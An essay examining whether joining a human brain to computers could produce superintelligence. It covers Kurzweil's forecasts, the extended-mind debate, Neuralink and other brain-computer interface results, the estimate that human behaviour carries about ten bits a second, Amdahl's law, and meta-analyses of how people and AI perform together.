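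By some definitions, a singularity requires superintelligence. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid rise in intelligence to superintelligence, so a rise that stopped short would not count. Ray Kurzweil's argument for the singularity starts instead from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology provides the tools to build the next one more quickly. For example, people used slide rules to design the first computers, then used computers to design better ones. In his account, this acceleration produces superintelligence along the way.

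Kurzweil did not expect the curve to reach infinity either. Ord found that in 2003 Kurzweil preferred an equation in which the growth rate keeps rising but the curve never becomes vertical, because he could not see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. Kurzweil thought this pattern was already visible in the long-run history of technology, well before any machine could think.

Human minds alone have already produced one self-reinforcing acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In his model, more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. Growth of that kind would reach infinity at a finite date. Instead, population growth has slowed since the 1960s, as people in richer countries chose to have fewer children.

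The argument from accelerating returns has the same weakness. Chips improved at a steady pace only because companies kept adding researchers and money, and neither can grow forever. For the acceleration to last, something else has to supply the extra research effort, and AI is the obvious candidate. It would not have to be superintelligent, as long as it was competent, cheap and available in very large numbers. But under Bostrom's definition, millions of competent AIs doing research together might count as a collective superintelligence.

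## What merging with a machine could mean, and what exists today

People use "merging" for arrangements as different as consulting a chatbot all day and running a copy of a brain on a computer. The table orders six of them by how closely they join the person to the machine. BCI stands for brain-computer interface.

| Form | Parts that join | Flow of information | Where the thinking happens |
|---|---|---|---|
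| Tool in constant use | A person and an outside device | Both ways, through the senses, hands and voice | In the person, apart from the steps left to the tool |
| BCI that only reads | Neurons and a computer | From brain to computer, with replies through the senses | In the brain, plus whatever the computer does with its commands |
| BCI that also writes | Neurons and a computer | Both ways, directly | In the brain, which has to interpret the incoming signals |
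| Added tissue or virtual neurons | The cortex and extra neurons, living or simulated | Both ways, all the time | In the cortex and the addition together |
| Gradual replacement | The remaining neurons and artificial substitutes | Both ways, all the time | Less and less in living tissue |
| Uploading | A brain scan and a computer | Once, from brain to computer | Entirely in the computer |

People already use tools constantly, and both kinds of brain-computer interface exist in limited forms. Nobody has added virtual neurons to a human cortex, replaced a working brain neuron by neuron or uploaded a person.

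Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of virtual neurons. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects that during the 2030s microscopic devices will connect the upper layers of the cortex to simulated neurons in distant computers. This would be a closer union than a BCI that writes to the brain, which delivers a sensation, such as a flash of light or a touch on a finger, that the brain must then interpret. Added neurons would help form thoughts, and the person might not be able to tell which part of an idea came from the computer. Neurons grown in a laboratory could in principle play the same role if they formed connections with the cortex.

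In *The Singularity*, Chalmers described gradually replacing a brain's neurons. A tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it, and the process repeats until no original neurons are left. Like a perfect brain simulation, an exact imitation would add no intelligence, so any gain would have to come from running the artificial neurons faster or adding more of them.

Uploading doesn't fit the definition of merging well, because nothing connects the brain and the computer once the copy is running. If the scan destroys the brain, only the copy remains, and if the brain survives, there are two separate minds. Writers still count uploading as merging because it would turn a human mind into software, which people could then speed up or link to other programs. Whether the copy would be the same person is an open question. The technology is a long way off. In 2024 a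 consortium called FlyWire published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons, and a working copy would require more than a map of their connections.

### Otto's notebook

Constant tool use is the loosest form in the table and the hardest to classify, because the boundary between person and tool may be less clear than it looks. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark challenged that boundary with a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address there and sets off too.

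Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They saw no good reason to deny that a process is remembering just because it happens outside the head, so they considered the notebook part of Otto's mind.

Clark and Chalmers did not want every library book to count as part of someone's mind, so they listed features that make Otto's notebook special. He relies on it constantly, can easily get at its contents, and trusts what he finds without checking. Each entry is also there because he accepted it in the past, though they were less sure that this last feature was necessary.

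Many people now have a chatbot within reach all day and consult it about most things, so it passes the tests of constancy and easy access. The test of trust is harder to pass, because someone who checks each answer is treating the chatbot as an adviser. By that test, the user who comes closest to merging is the one who never checks. A new answer fails the test of past acceptance, since the user has never seen it before. The notes that some chatbots keep about a user's plans and preferences might pass, at least where the user has approved them. By these standards, a chatbot's saved notes could be part of the user's mind, while its new answers are more like another person's advice. That likeness would not necessarily rule the answers out, because Clark and Chalmers thought one person's mental states could sometimes be partly made up of another's.

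Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that Clark and Chalmers confused being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. Glasses change what someone sees, but they do not see anything. They also argued that the words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people agree to read them that way, whereas a thought has its meaning without such agreement. Robert Rupert, another philosopher, described the case more simply, saying that Otto has an ordinary mind that makes heavy use of a notebook. He added that human memory works in ways that no notebook does. For example, old memories can make it harder to learn new things.

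Rupert's description explains everything Otto does, so the case does not force anyone to accept an extended mind. Clark and Chalmers could reply that his description adds a needless step. We explain Inga's walk by her belief about the museum, and if we don't explain Otto's the same way, we need a longer explanation that includes his beliefs about his notebook. The two sides agree about what Otto can do, and disagree mainly about whether "mind" should cover the notebook.

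In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark thinks that people have always been hybrid thinkers who build outside resources into how they solve problems, and that the fear of new tools making us stupid goes back at least to Plato's worries about writing. He gives the example of the board game Go, in which the best human players' moves became more original after programs began to beat them, and not only because the players copied the programs. But he wants people to learn when to rely on an AI system and when to question it, and he wants designers to make that easier. He does not recommend trusting a chatbot as Otto trusts his notebook. This is sensible, but slightly at odds with the original conditions, under which automatic trust helped to make the notebook part of Otto.

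If Clark is right, many people have already merged with machines in a weak sense, and their ancestors did so when they learned to write. This tells us little about superintelligence. The notebook only brings Otto up to Inga's level, and calling a chatbot part of someone's mind does not increase what the two can achieve together. How much the machine contributes matters more, and that does not depend on how close it is to the brain. For example, Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours in October 2026 with a man who had lost his speech and built a prototype that lets him think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. An AI agent then carries out the task on his computer by itself. Although the electrodes are inside his brain, his relation to the agent is the same as that of anyone who types a request.

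### Neuralink

Neuralink's implant reads signals from the brain but does not send signals into it. In *The Merge*, Vance describes its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident at a lake in 2016. For eight years he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. On 28 January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of bone from his skull, and the company's robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement.

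A paralysed person's motor cortex still becomes active when he tries to move, although the signals no longer reach the muscles. Electrodes pick up this activity, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements and turns them into commands for a cursor. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), which collects Neuralink's published figures, reports that users begin by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

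Some of the threads in Arbaugh's implant soon pulled back out of the tissue. Only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes were working at one stage, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. He could still control a cursor. He has used the implant to play chess and has gone back to studying, this time neuroscience. By October 2026 he had recorded more than 9,000 hours of brain activity, or about nine hours for every day since the operation, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Neuralink changed its methods after his case and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 recipients.

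The company had 21 recipients in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, probably about a third of everyone with an implanted BCI. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the founder of a rival firm, who put the worldwide total at around one hundred in October.

Neuralink's best cursor speed is 11.32 bits per second, which a participant known as P15 reached in 2026. The previous company record was 10.39. The usual way of calculating such figures gives a person credit for each correct choice on a grid of targets and takes credit away for each mistake:

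bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct choices − wrong choices) ÷ seconds

N is the number of targets. On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct choice would be worth 10 bits, so 11.32 bits per second would mean slightly more than one correct choice per second. The best of three volunteers in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second in 2017. However, Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) cautions that laboratories use different tasks and calculation methods, and that the record comes from Neuralink's own publication.

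The company says an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Matching that speed is an enormous gain for someone who can't move, but a healthy person would need brain surgery to get something about as good as a mouse.

The more useful advance in 2026 may be that some users spend less time recalibrating the implant's software. Brain signals drift from day to day, so participants had to spend about 55 minutes a week on this. Neuralink trained new software on over 50,000 hours of recordings, and Chip.pl reports that some users now need about ten minutes a week. In one experiment, a participant could still use settings from about 20 months earlier.

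Musk's plans go well beyond what exists today. On the last day of 2025, he announced that Neuralink would begin high-volume production in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported. Eleven months later, only 30-odd people in total had received the implant. In October 2026, he promised that within a few years the implant's output would be far faster than the fastest human speech or typing. The company has also received permission for a "pivotal" trial in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A pivotal trial is a late-stage test that a company uses to support its request to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant is still experimental and that permission to run the trial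 does not mean it has been approved.

### Speech implants

Speech implants work on the same principle. Electrodes record from the brain areas that direct the lips, tongue and larynx while a person tries to talk, and software turns the activity into speech sounds and then words. The table gives the main results, along with one for a typing implant that reads attempted finger movements. The word error rate is roughly the share of words the software gets wrong.

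| Group | Words per minute | Word error rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000-word vocabulary |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% | Vocabulary of about 1,000 words |
| University of California, Davis, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000-word vocabulary, with use in ordinary conversation |
| BrainGate typing implant, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% | Best speed of one of two participants |
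| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000-word vocabulary, one person's first week |

Speed and accuracy have mostly come from different laboratories. In the Stanford study, about one word in four was wrong, while the Davis implant was slower but got only one word in 40 wrong. HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech* describes the Davis implant's user, Casey Harrell, a 45-year-old man with ALS who used it to talk for more than 248 hours in a synthetic version of his old voice.

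If Neuralink's figures hold up, they combine high speed with fairly high accuracy. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, notes that the company has not published a full paper. It is unclear whether 75 words per minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading out sentences supplied by the researchers. Another company, Paradromics, announced in September 2026 that the first user of its speech implant had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone, but this too is a company's statement about one person.

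*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a paper from the Davis group, provides the strongest evidence that someone can use such an implant in daily life. Over 19 months, a man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He used it to speak more than 183,000 sentences and control his computer, and he kept a full-time job.

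Even an implant that only reads brain activity can become part of a feedback loop if the user hears its output. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, describes a speech implant that turns brain activity into sound in less than a hundredth of a second. Users hear the voice as they try to speak and can adjust what they are doing, much as people do with their natural voices.

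None of these devices monitors a person's thoughts. Neuralink's implant, for instance, responds to a deliberate attempt to say words or move a finger, and *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) states that it does not pick up stray thoughts or memories. Researchers elsewhere decoded silent inner speech in 2025, but not reliably. Speech implants are also still slower than ordinary speech, at around 150 words per minute, so a healthy person can currently tell a computer something faster by speaking to it.

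### Reading the brain without surgery

Merging on a large scale would probably need a wearable device, because few people would consider a brain implant. In *The mind becomes readable*, Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, cites a 2024 survey in which only one person in five would consider one, and only 11 per cent of people in the United States. He also describes the best recent result from recording brain activity outside the skull. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Meta and several European laboratories recorded people's brains as they typed, using magnetoencephalography, which detects the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. With 90 hours of recordings, their software identified 61 per cent of the words correctly, and its accuracy kept improving as they added data.

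This is impressive for a method that requires no surgery, but about two words in five were wrong. The participants were also typing, so the software was recovering text that the computer already had. Silent thoughts without finger movements may be much harder to decode. Magnetoencephalography scanners are also usually large machines in shielded rooms, so wearable interfaces will need better hardware as well as better software to become part of daily life by the end of the decade, as Vogels forecasts.

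A start-up called Conduit is betting that more data will solve the decoding problem. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, reports that Conduit's software gets steadily better at guessing what people were writing each time the hours of data are multiplied. She imagines wearing a headband at work in 2027, looking at a chart and vaguely sensing that its labels are confusing. The software would turn this into a clear instruction to relabel the legend and describe each line, and an AI agent would carry it out. She expects the link to run both ways by 2035, with answers arriving as flashes of intuition.

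Her example for 2027 also raises the problem of whose thought is being expressed. The headband supplies a noisy hint, and a language model turns it into a precise request based on what people tend to say. She compares this to satellite navigation, where a rough position becomes useful once you add a map. But when the hint is weak, most of the content comes from the language model. The software could produce a sensible instruction that the person never had in mind, and the person might accept it because it was sensible. Better decoding scores would not rule this out, since software that guesses well can score well with very little information from the brain.

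Merge Labs, which Sam Altman helped to found, has much more money but fewer results so far. Infobae reports that it opened with $252 million and that OpenAI is its main investor. The company plans to use molecules instead of electrodes to connect with neurons, ultrasound to carry information through the tissue, and changes in blood flow to detect brain activity indirectly. Blood flow changes a second or more after the neurons do and reflects the activity of many neurons together, so the software has to infer more. OpenAI may also work with Merge Labs on AI models that interpret people's intentions. A rival, Bridge Neurotech, has started recruiting healthy adults for a first ultrasound study, in which they will do simple tasks while a device measures their brain activity.

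Subsense is at an even earlier stage. The company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to read from neurons or stimulate them. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) is a first-hand account of the September 2026 event where Subsense introduced Kurzweil as an adviser on its products and vision. The cap on display did not work. Subsense has raised $27 million and has experimented on mice but not on people. It hopes to begin with medical uses and sell to consumers later.

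### Writing to the brain, and the question of reasoning

Devices that send signals into the nervous system are older than those that decode speech from brain activity. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. Other implants treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating areas deep in the brain. Neuralink plans a visual implant called Blindsight, which was awaiting regulatory approval in January 2026.

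A few researchers have combined the two directions. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in 2021 on a paralysed man who controlled a robot arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When they added signals that let him feel what the robot hand was touching, he picked up and moved objects in about half the time. This is the clearest case of a two-way BCI making someone better at a task, though most people do this task easily without any device.

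Memory research has come closest to improving thinking. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. They recorded the patterns of brain activity that went with successful remembering and played them back while the patients took memory tests. Scores rose by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, and the tests measured recall of recent images, not reasoning.

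In 2025, George Zacharopoulos and colleagues passed a weak, randomly varying current through the scalps of healthy young adults while they practised mental arithmetic. The current helped some of them learn calculation, particularly those with weaker connections between the front of the brain and areas further back. This was a modest boost to practice at one skill, and the current carried no information from a computer.

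No device appears to have raised a healthy person's general ability to reason. The implants have gone to people with paralysis or other serious conditions, and the studies that read brain activity in healthy people have measured how well software can interpret it. If people wearing a BCI headband that includes an AI system solved harder problems than people without one, the AI alone might explain the difference. A fair trial would give the comparison group the same AI through a keyboard to test whether the direct brain connection added anything.

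## Whether a brain joined to a computer would out-reason any human

No implant or headband has yet made a healthy person a better reasoner, so the claim that future ones will do so rests on argument. Its advocates rarely spell out every step, but they need something like these four premises:

1. Biology limits the size and speed of a human brain.
2. People can add computing capacity almost without limit.
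3. An interface can make the added capacity work as part of one thinker.
4. More capacity makes a thinker reason better, not only faster.

A person with enough added computing capacity would out-reason everyone who has only a brain if four claims are true: biology limits the brain, computing can keep growing, an interface can join the two, and the extra capacity would improve reasoning. Few people dispute the first two. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and neurons are slow, while a company can keep adding buildings to a data centre until money or electricity runs out. Most of the disagreement is about the other two.

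If a computer could already out-reason every human, it would presumably still do so when joined to a brain, even if the brain contributed nothing. Merging is a route to superintelligence only if adding the brain improves on what the computer does alone.

### Kurzweil's figures

Ray Kurzweil's version of the argument is the best known. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he compares neurons, which run at several hundred cycles a second, with digital chips, which run at several billion. He estimates that the whole brain performs around 10^14 computations a second, in a passage reproduced on Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes* page.

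An interface would need to handle only some of that activity. Much of it takes place at lower levels of the brain, and some, such as regulating digestion, has nothing to do with thought. Kurzweil wants to reach only the upper layers of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that does most of our abstract thinking. In an extract that Znews published in Vietnamese, he estimates that this would take millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes.

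He expects microscopic devices called nanobots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s, without surgery. People could then keep adding layers of simulated cortex on top of the first. By that time, he expects the nonbiological part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 the extension would be "many millions-fold".

The last figure is uncertain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as promising a billionfold gain by the same year, about a thousand times more. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how his 2005 book arrived at 2045, and finds that he mostly extrapolated hardware trends and guessed how much machine computation it would take to greatly disrupt society.

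As a hardware forecast, though, the millionfold figure is consistent with Kurzweil's other numbers. He says that $1,000 bought up to 130 trillion computations a second in 2023, and that the amount doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, a million times his estimate for the brain, 10^14 computations a second, would cost a little over $8,000 in 2045. That estimate could be much too low, since *Artificial Stupidity* cites an upper figure of about 10^17 from Nick Bostrom. But a thousandfold error would add only ten doublings, a delay of about 13 years.

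Computations per second are a poor measure of reasoning. If the brain performs 10^14 computations per second, as Kurzweil estimates, then $1,000 of hardware had already overtaken it by 2023, with 130 trillion. But nobody could buy a machine that reasoned as well as a person for $1,000 that year. A millionfold gain in computing capacity might therefore bring a much smaller gain in reasoning, and it isn't clear what a millionfold gain in reasoning would mean.

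### Ten bits a second

Elon Musk has explained Neuralink's purpose by saying that "we have a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think he is wrong about where the problem lies. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, whatever part of the body produces it. Meister described this rate to The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

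A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

To test whether the fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver first studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and turns it from memory. In one record attempt the study phase took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any need for the hands. Other activities give rates of the same order:

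| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Ten bits a second is therefore a rough typical value, and some activities run several times faster. Eight hours at 10 bits a second comes to 36 kilobytes, and even at 50 bits a second it would be only 180 kilobytes. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, so the brain already receives far more than it uses. If the limit lies in the brain, a faster connection to a computer would not help.

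A better connection between brain and computer helps when the device limits the speed. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people reached about 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with the brain interface and about 5 to 6 with the mouse, so the interface had plenty of room to improve. But Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits a second is already close to that estimate.

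Some researchers think the estimate leaves out too much. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for reasoning. The implant maker Paradromics, which has an interest in the answer, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, measured ten times a second. This treats all ten positions as equally likely at each measurement, but an elbow is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so most of those bits are predictable.

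A more serious gap is that every measurement comes from people using their natural senses and muscles. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that an unmeasured, faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, but doubts that an interface could simply release it, because a brain contains many words and actions that a person considers and then rejects. An implant that picked up all of them would collect more information about its user, but the user would still have to decide which to express.

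The estimate also measures the information entering and leaving a person, not the amount of thinking in between. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits, even if a grandmaster spends ten minutes finding a brilliant one. A chess program's move conveys no more. The 10-bit figure is therefore a limit on how quickly a person can exchange instructions and answers with a machine, and it is strong evidence against Musk's picture of a fast mind held back by slow fingers. It is weaker evidence against Kurzweil's proposal, in which most of the information would never pass through a conscious choice.

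### Adding cortex instead of a channel

Bostrom was sceptical of implants in *Superintelligence* (2014), partly for practical reasons. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body. He also argued that sending more data into the brain would do little to improve thinking unless the parts of the brain that make sense of the data improved too. Eyes, for example, are useful because a large visual cortex has evolved to interpret what they send.

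Thoughts are also hard to transfer directly. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing complex ideas. Bostrom allowed that a brain with a permanent implant might gradually learn to use it. But an implant that added a great deal of intelligence might itself have to be a general intelligence, in which case it would work just as well outside the skull.

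Kurzweil's plan answers the objection about making sense of the data, because he would add cortex as well as a connection to the computer, and the new neurons would do some of the interpreting. The brain contains a rough model for such a connection in the roughly 200 million nerve fibres that join its two hemispheres. Nobody notices having two halves while these fibres are intact, but when surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, each half can react to things the other hasn't seen. Fast internal connections can produce one thinker even if that person types slowly, and tens of millions of artificial connections would not be absurdly few compared with the brain's 200 million.

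But the hemispheres develop together, from the same genes and with the same kinds of cells, and adjust to each other throughout childhood. Simulated neurons would share none of this history. Kurzweil's book uses guesses made by IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to show how alien the machine's processing was. Watson correctly answered a clue about the European Parliament, for example, but its third choice was "universal suffrage". In "We Are the Borg", a review of the book in *The American Scholar*, Sam Kean asks why connecting a brain to something so alien would produce anything better than an incoherent jumble.

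Cochlear implants partly answer Kean, because their users learn to understand speech from signals very different from those of a healthy ear. But these implants only deliver sensations, and no one has shown that a brain can learn to form thoughts jointly with a device.

Learning would probably take a long time too. Jiang considers copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscle control, senses and past experience, and it almost certainly wouldn't. A skill depends on a brain and body that have trained together, so stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas could be transferred directly. These matter more for reasoning than piano playing does, but Bostrom's point about formats applies to them too, because an abstract idea has to connect with what the recipient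 already knows.

One thinker might still span a brain and a computer, but the evidence suggests that new cortex would have to develop its function over years, as a child's does. Kurzweil's timetable allows little time for that, with about a decade between the first nanobots and the millionfold gain.

### Whether more capacity gives better reasoning

Kurzweil's main evidence that a brain joined to a computer would out-reason any human comes from evolution. When our ancestors last gained more neocortex, about two million years ago, "we became humans," he says, and he expects a similar leap when people gain more in the cloud. He imagines a monkey watching a film. It might recognise that the people on the screen were talking, but it would not understand that their metal armour meant the story took place in the Middle Ages. People with extended brains might find our art as limited as we would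 find a monkey's.

The comparison is suggestive, since human ancestors grew larger brains and gained new kinds of ability. But natural selection was also rearranging those brains over tens of thousands of generations, so growth may explain only part of the gain. Size alone is clearly not enough, since by one count the long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a person.

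AI provides better evidence for the premise, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with training computation. Extra capacity does seem to improve reasoning when a system trains with it. However, developers train the whole network on enormous amounts of text, and simulated neurons that learned only from their owner's life would have much less to learn from. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed about 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. They put the brain's storage capacity at up to 50 terabytes, which they consider a large overestimate. Even a hundredth of that would be more than anyone could fill, so on these figures people aren't limited by a lack of storage.

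The simulated neurons could instead be trained in advance, like today's AI models. The extended person would then reason better from the start, but the improvement would come from the attached AI system, so the question of what the brain adds would remain.

Thinking about many things at once might improve the quality of reasoning. A person who could pursue a thousand lines of thought at once would have a large advantage in chess, mathematics and much else, but people seem able to follow only one at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible continuations one after another. Zheng and Meister think this limit may go back to the earliest animals with nervous systems, which steered towards food and needed to choose only one direction at a time. Extra cortex might remove the limit if it comes from a shortage of some kind of circuit, but might leave it unchanged if it comes from the way the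 brain settles on one action. Nobody knows which explanation is right, and Kurzweil's claim about better reasoning depends heavily on the answer.

### What the human part would contribute

Suppose the interface works and the brain and the computer share a piece of reasoning. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, shows how much the slower partner would matter. If a person has to do a share s of the steps, and a machine does the rest k times faster than the person would, then

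overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Suppose a problem would take 100 hours of human thought, and a person must still do 1 per cent of the work, which takes one hour. The person and the machine can't work at the same time. A machine a thousand times faster than a person would finish the other 99 hours of work in about six minutes, so the whole job would take about 66 minutes and go about 91 times faster. An infinitely fast machine would save only those six minutes, so the job could never go more than 100 times faster.

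| Share of steps the person must do | Greatest possible speed-up | Human time in a 2,000-hour working year of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 200 hours |
| 1% | 100 times | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 2 hours |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 times | 7.2 seconds |

The combined system could think a million times faster than a person only if it used no more than 7.2 seconds of human work on a task that would take the person a working year of 2,000 hours. At 10 bits a second, the person would contribute at most 72 bits, or roughly 14 typed words.

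The mathematicians working through OpenAI's 722 papers already face this problem, because a faster model would not shorten their part of the job.

Speeding up the brain itself doesn't look easy either. Jiang points out that mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in size, yet their main electrical rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies. One explanation is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, so the brains that control them have to work on similar timescales. Forming human intentions thousands of times faster would be far outside anything brains evolved to do.

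Amdahl's law is less restrictive if the person and the machine can work at the same time. A person might also take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner, so that each human decision directs more machine work. The law describes only speed, so a slow human contribution might still make the answers better.

Accuracy has a similar limit, however. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate a quantity, such as the strength of a new material, and their errors are independent. The best combination weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its typical error. If the two are equally good, the combined estimate has an error about 29 per cent smaller than either alone. If the machine's typical error is half the person's, adding the person's estimate reduces the machine's error by about 11 per cent. If the machine's error is a tenth of the person's, the person's estimate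 should get about 1 per cent of the weight, and adding it reduces the error by half of 1 per cent.

Advocates of merging face a dilemma. If the brain does an essential share of the reasoning, it limits the rest of the system. If it does only a tiny share, the computer would reason almost as well alone. As the computer improves, it becomes harder to divide the work in a way that avoids both problems.

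Even a small human contribution can be extremely valuable. Ten bits can specify one of 1,024 projects, and the right choice might matter more than all the work that follows. Licklider gave people this kind of role in his plan for symbiosis. But a person can make that choice with a keyboard, without connecting their brain to the computer. And if the choice is about what people want, it guides the machine's reasoning without improving it.

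The brain could also contribute if it had information the machine lacked, or if it made different mistakes. A doctor, for example, may remember how a patient looked last year. Such knowledge is an advantage today, though the advantage shrinks whenever someone writes the information down or gives the machine a camera.

Kurzweil accepts that the biological part would do very little. If capacity grew a millionfold, the original brain would supply about a millionth of it. He doesn't see this as a problem because he considers the whole system to be the person. That may be a reasonable view of identity, but the added machinery would still do nearly all the reasoning. Chalmers came close to the same conclusion when he suggested that the biological core might eventually disappear.

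### People working with AI

People already reason with AI systems through screens and keyboards, so researchers can measure how well the combination works. In the largest review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and kept those that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. This left 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 results. They converted the results to Hedges' g, a common scale that expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

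| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creative tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People clearly did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. It did outperform the better partner on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

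Whether combining people with AI improved results depended most on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people managed 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to ignore it. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so poor judgement about when to trust the AI could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

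This counts against combining people with superintelligence, which by definition is better than people at virtually everything. But the evidence has limits. The AI systems are old now, and about 85 per cent of the results came from decisions with a fixed set of options. The review also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a combination might be most useful. The researchers divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance in only three experiments. Those combinations did a little better than either partner alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

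Chess has tested how well people reason with a computer's help. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were unusually good at choosing what their computers should examine, and Kasparov concluded that a good working method could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

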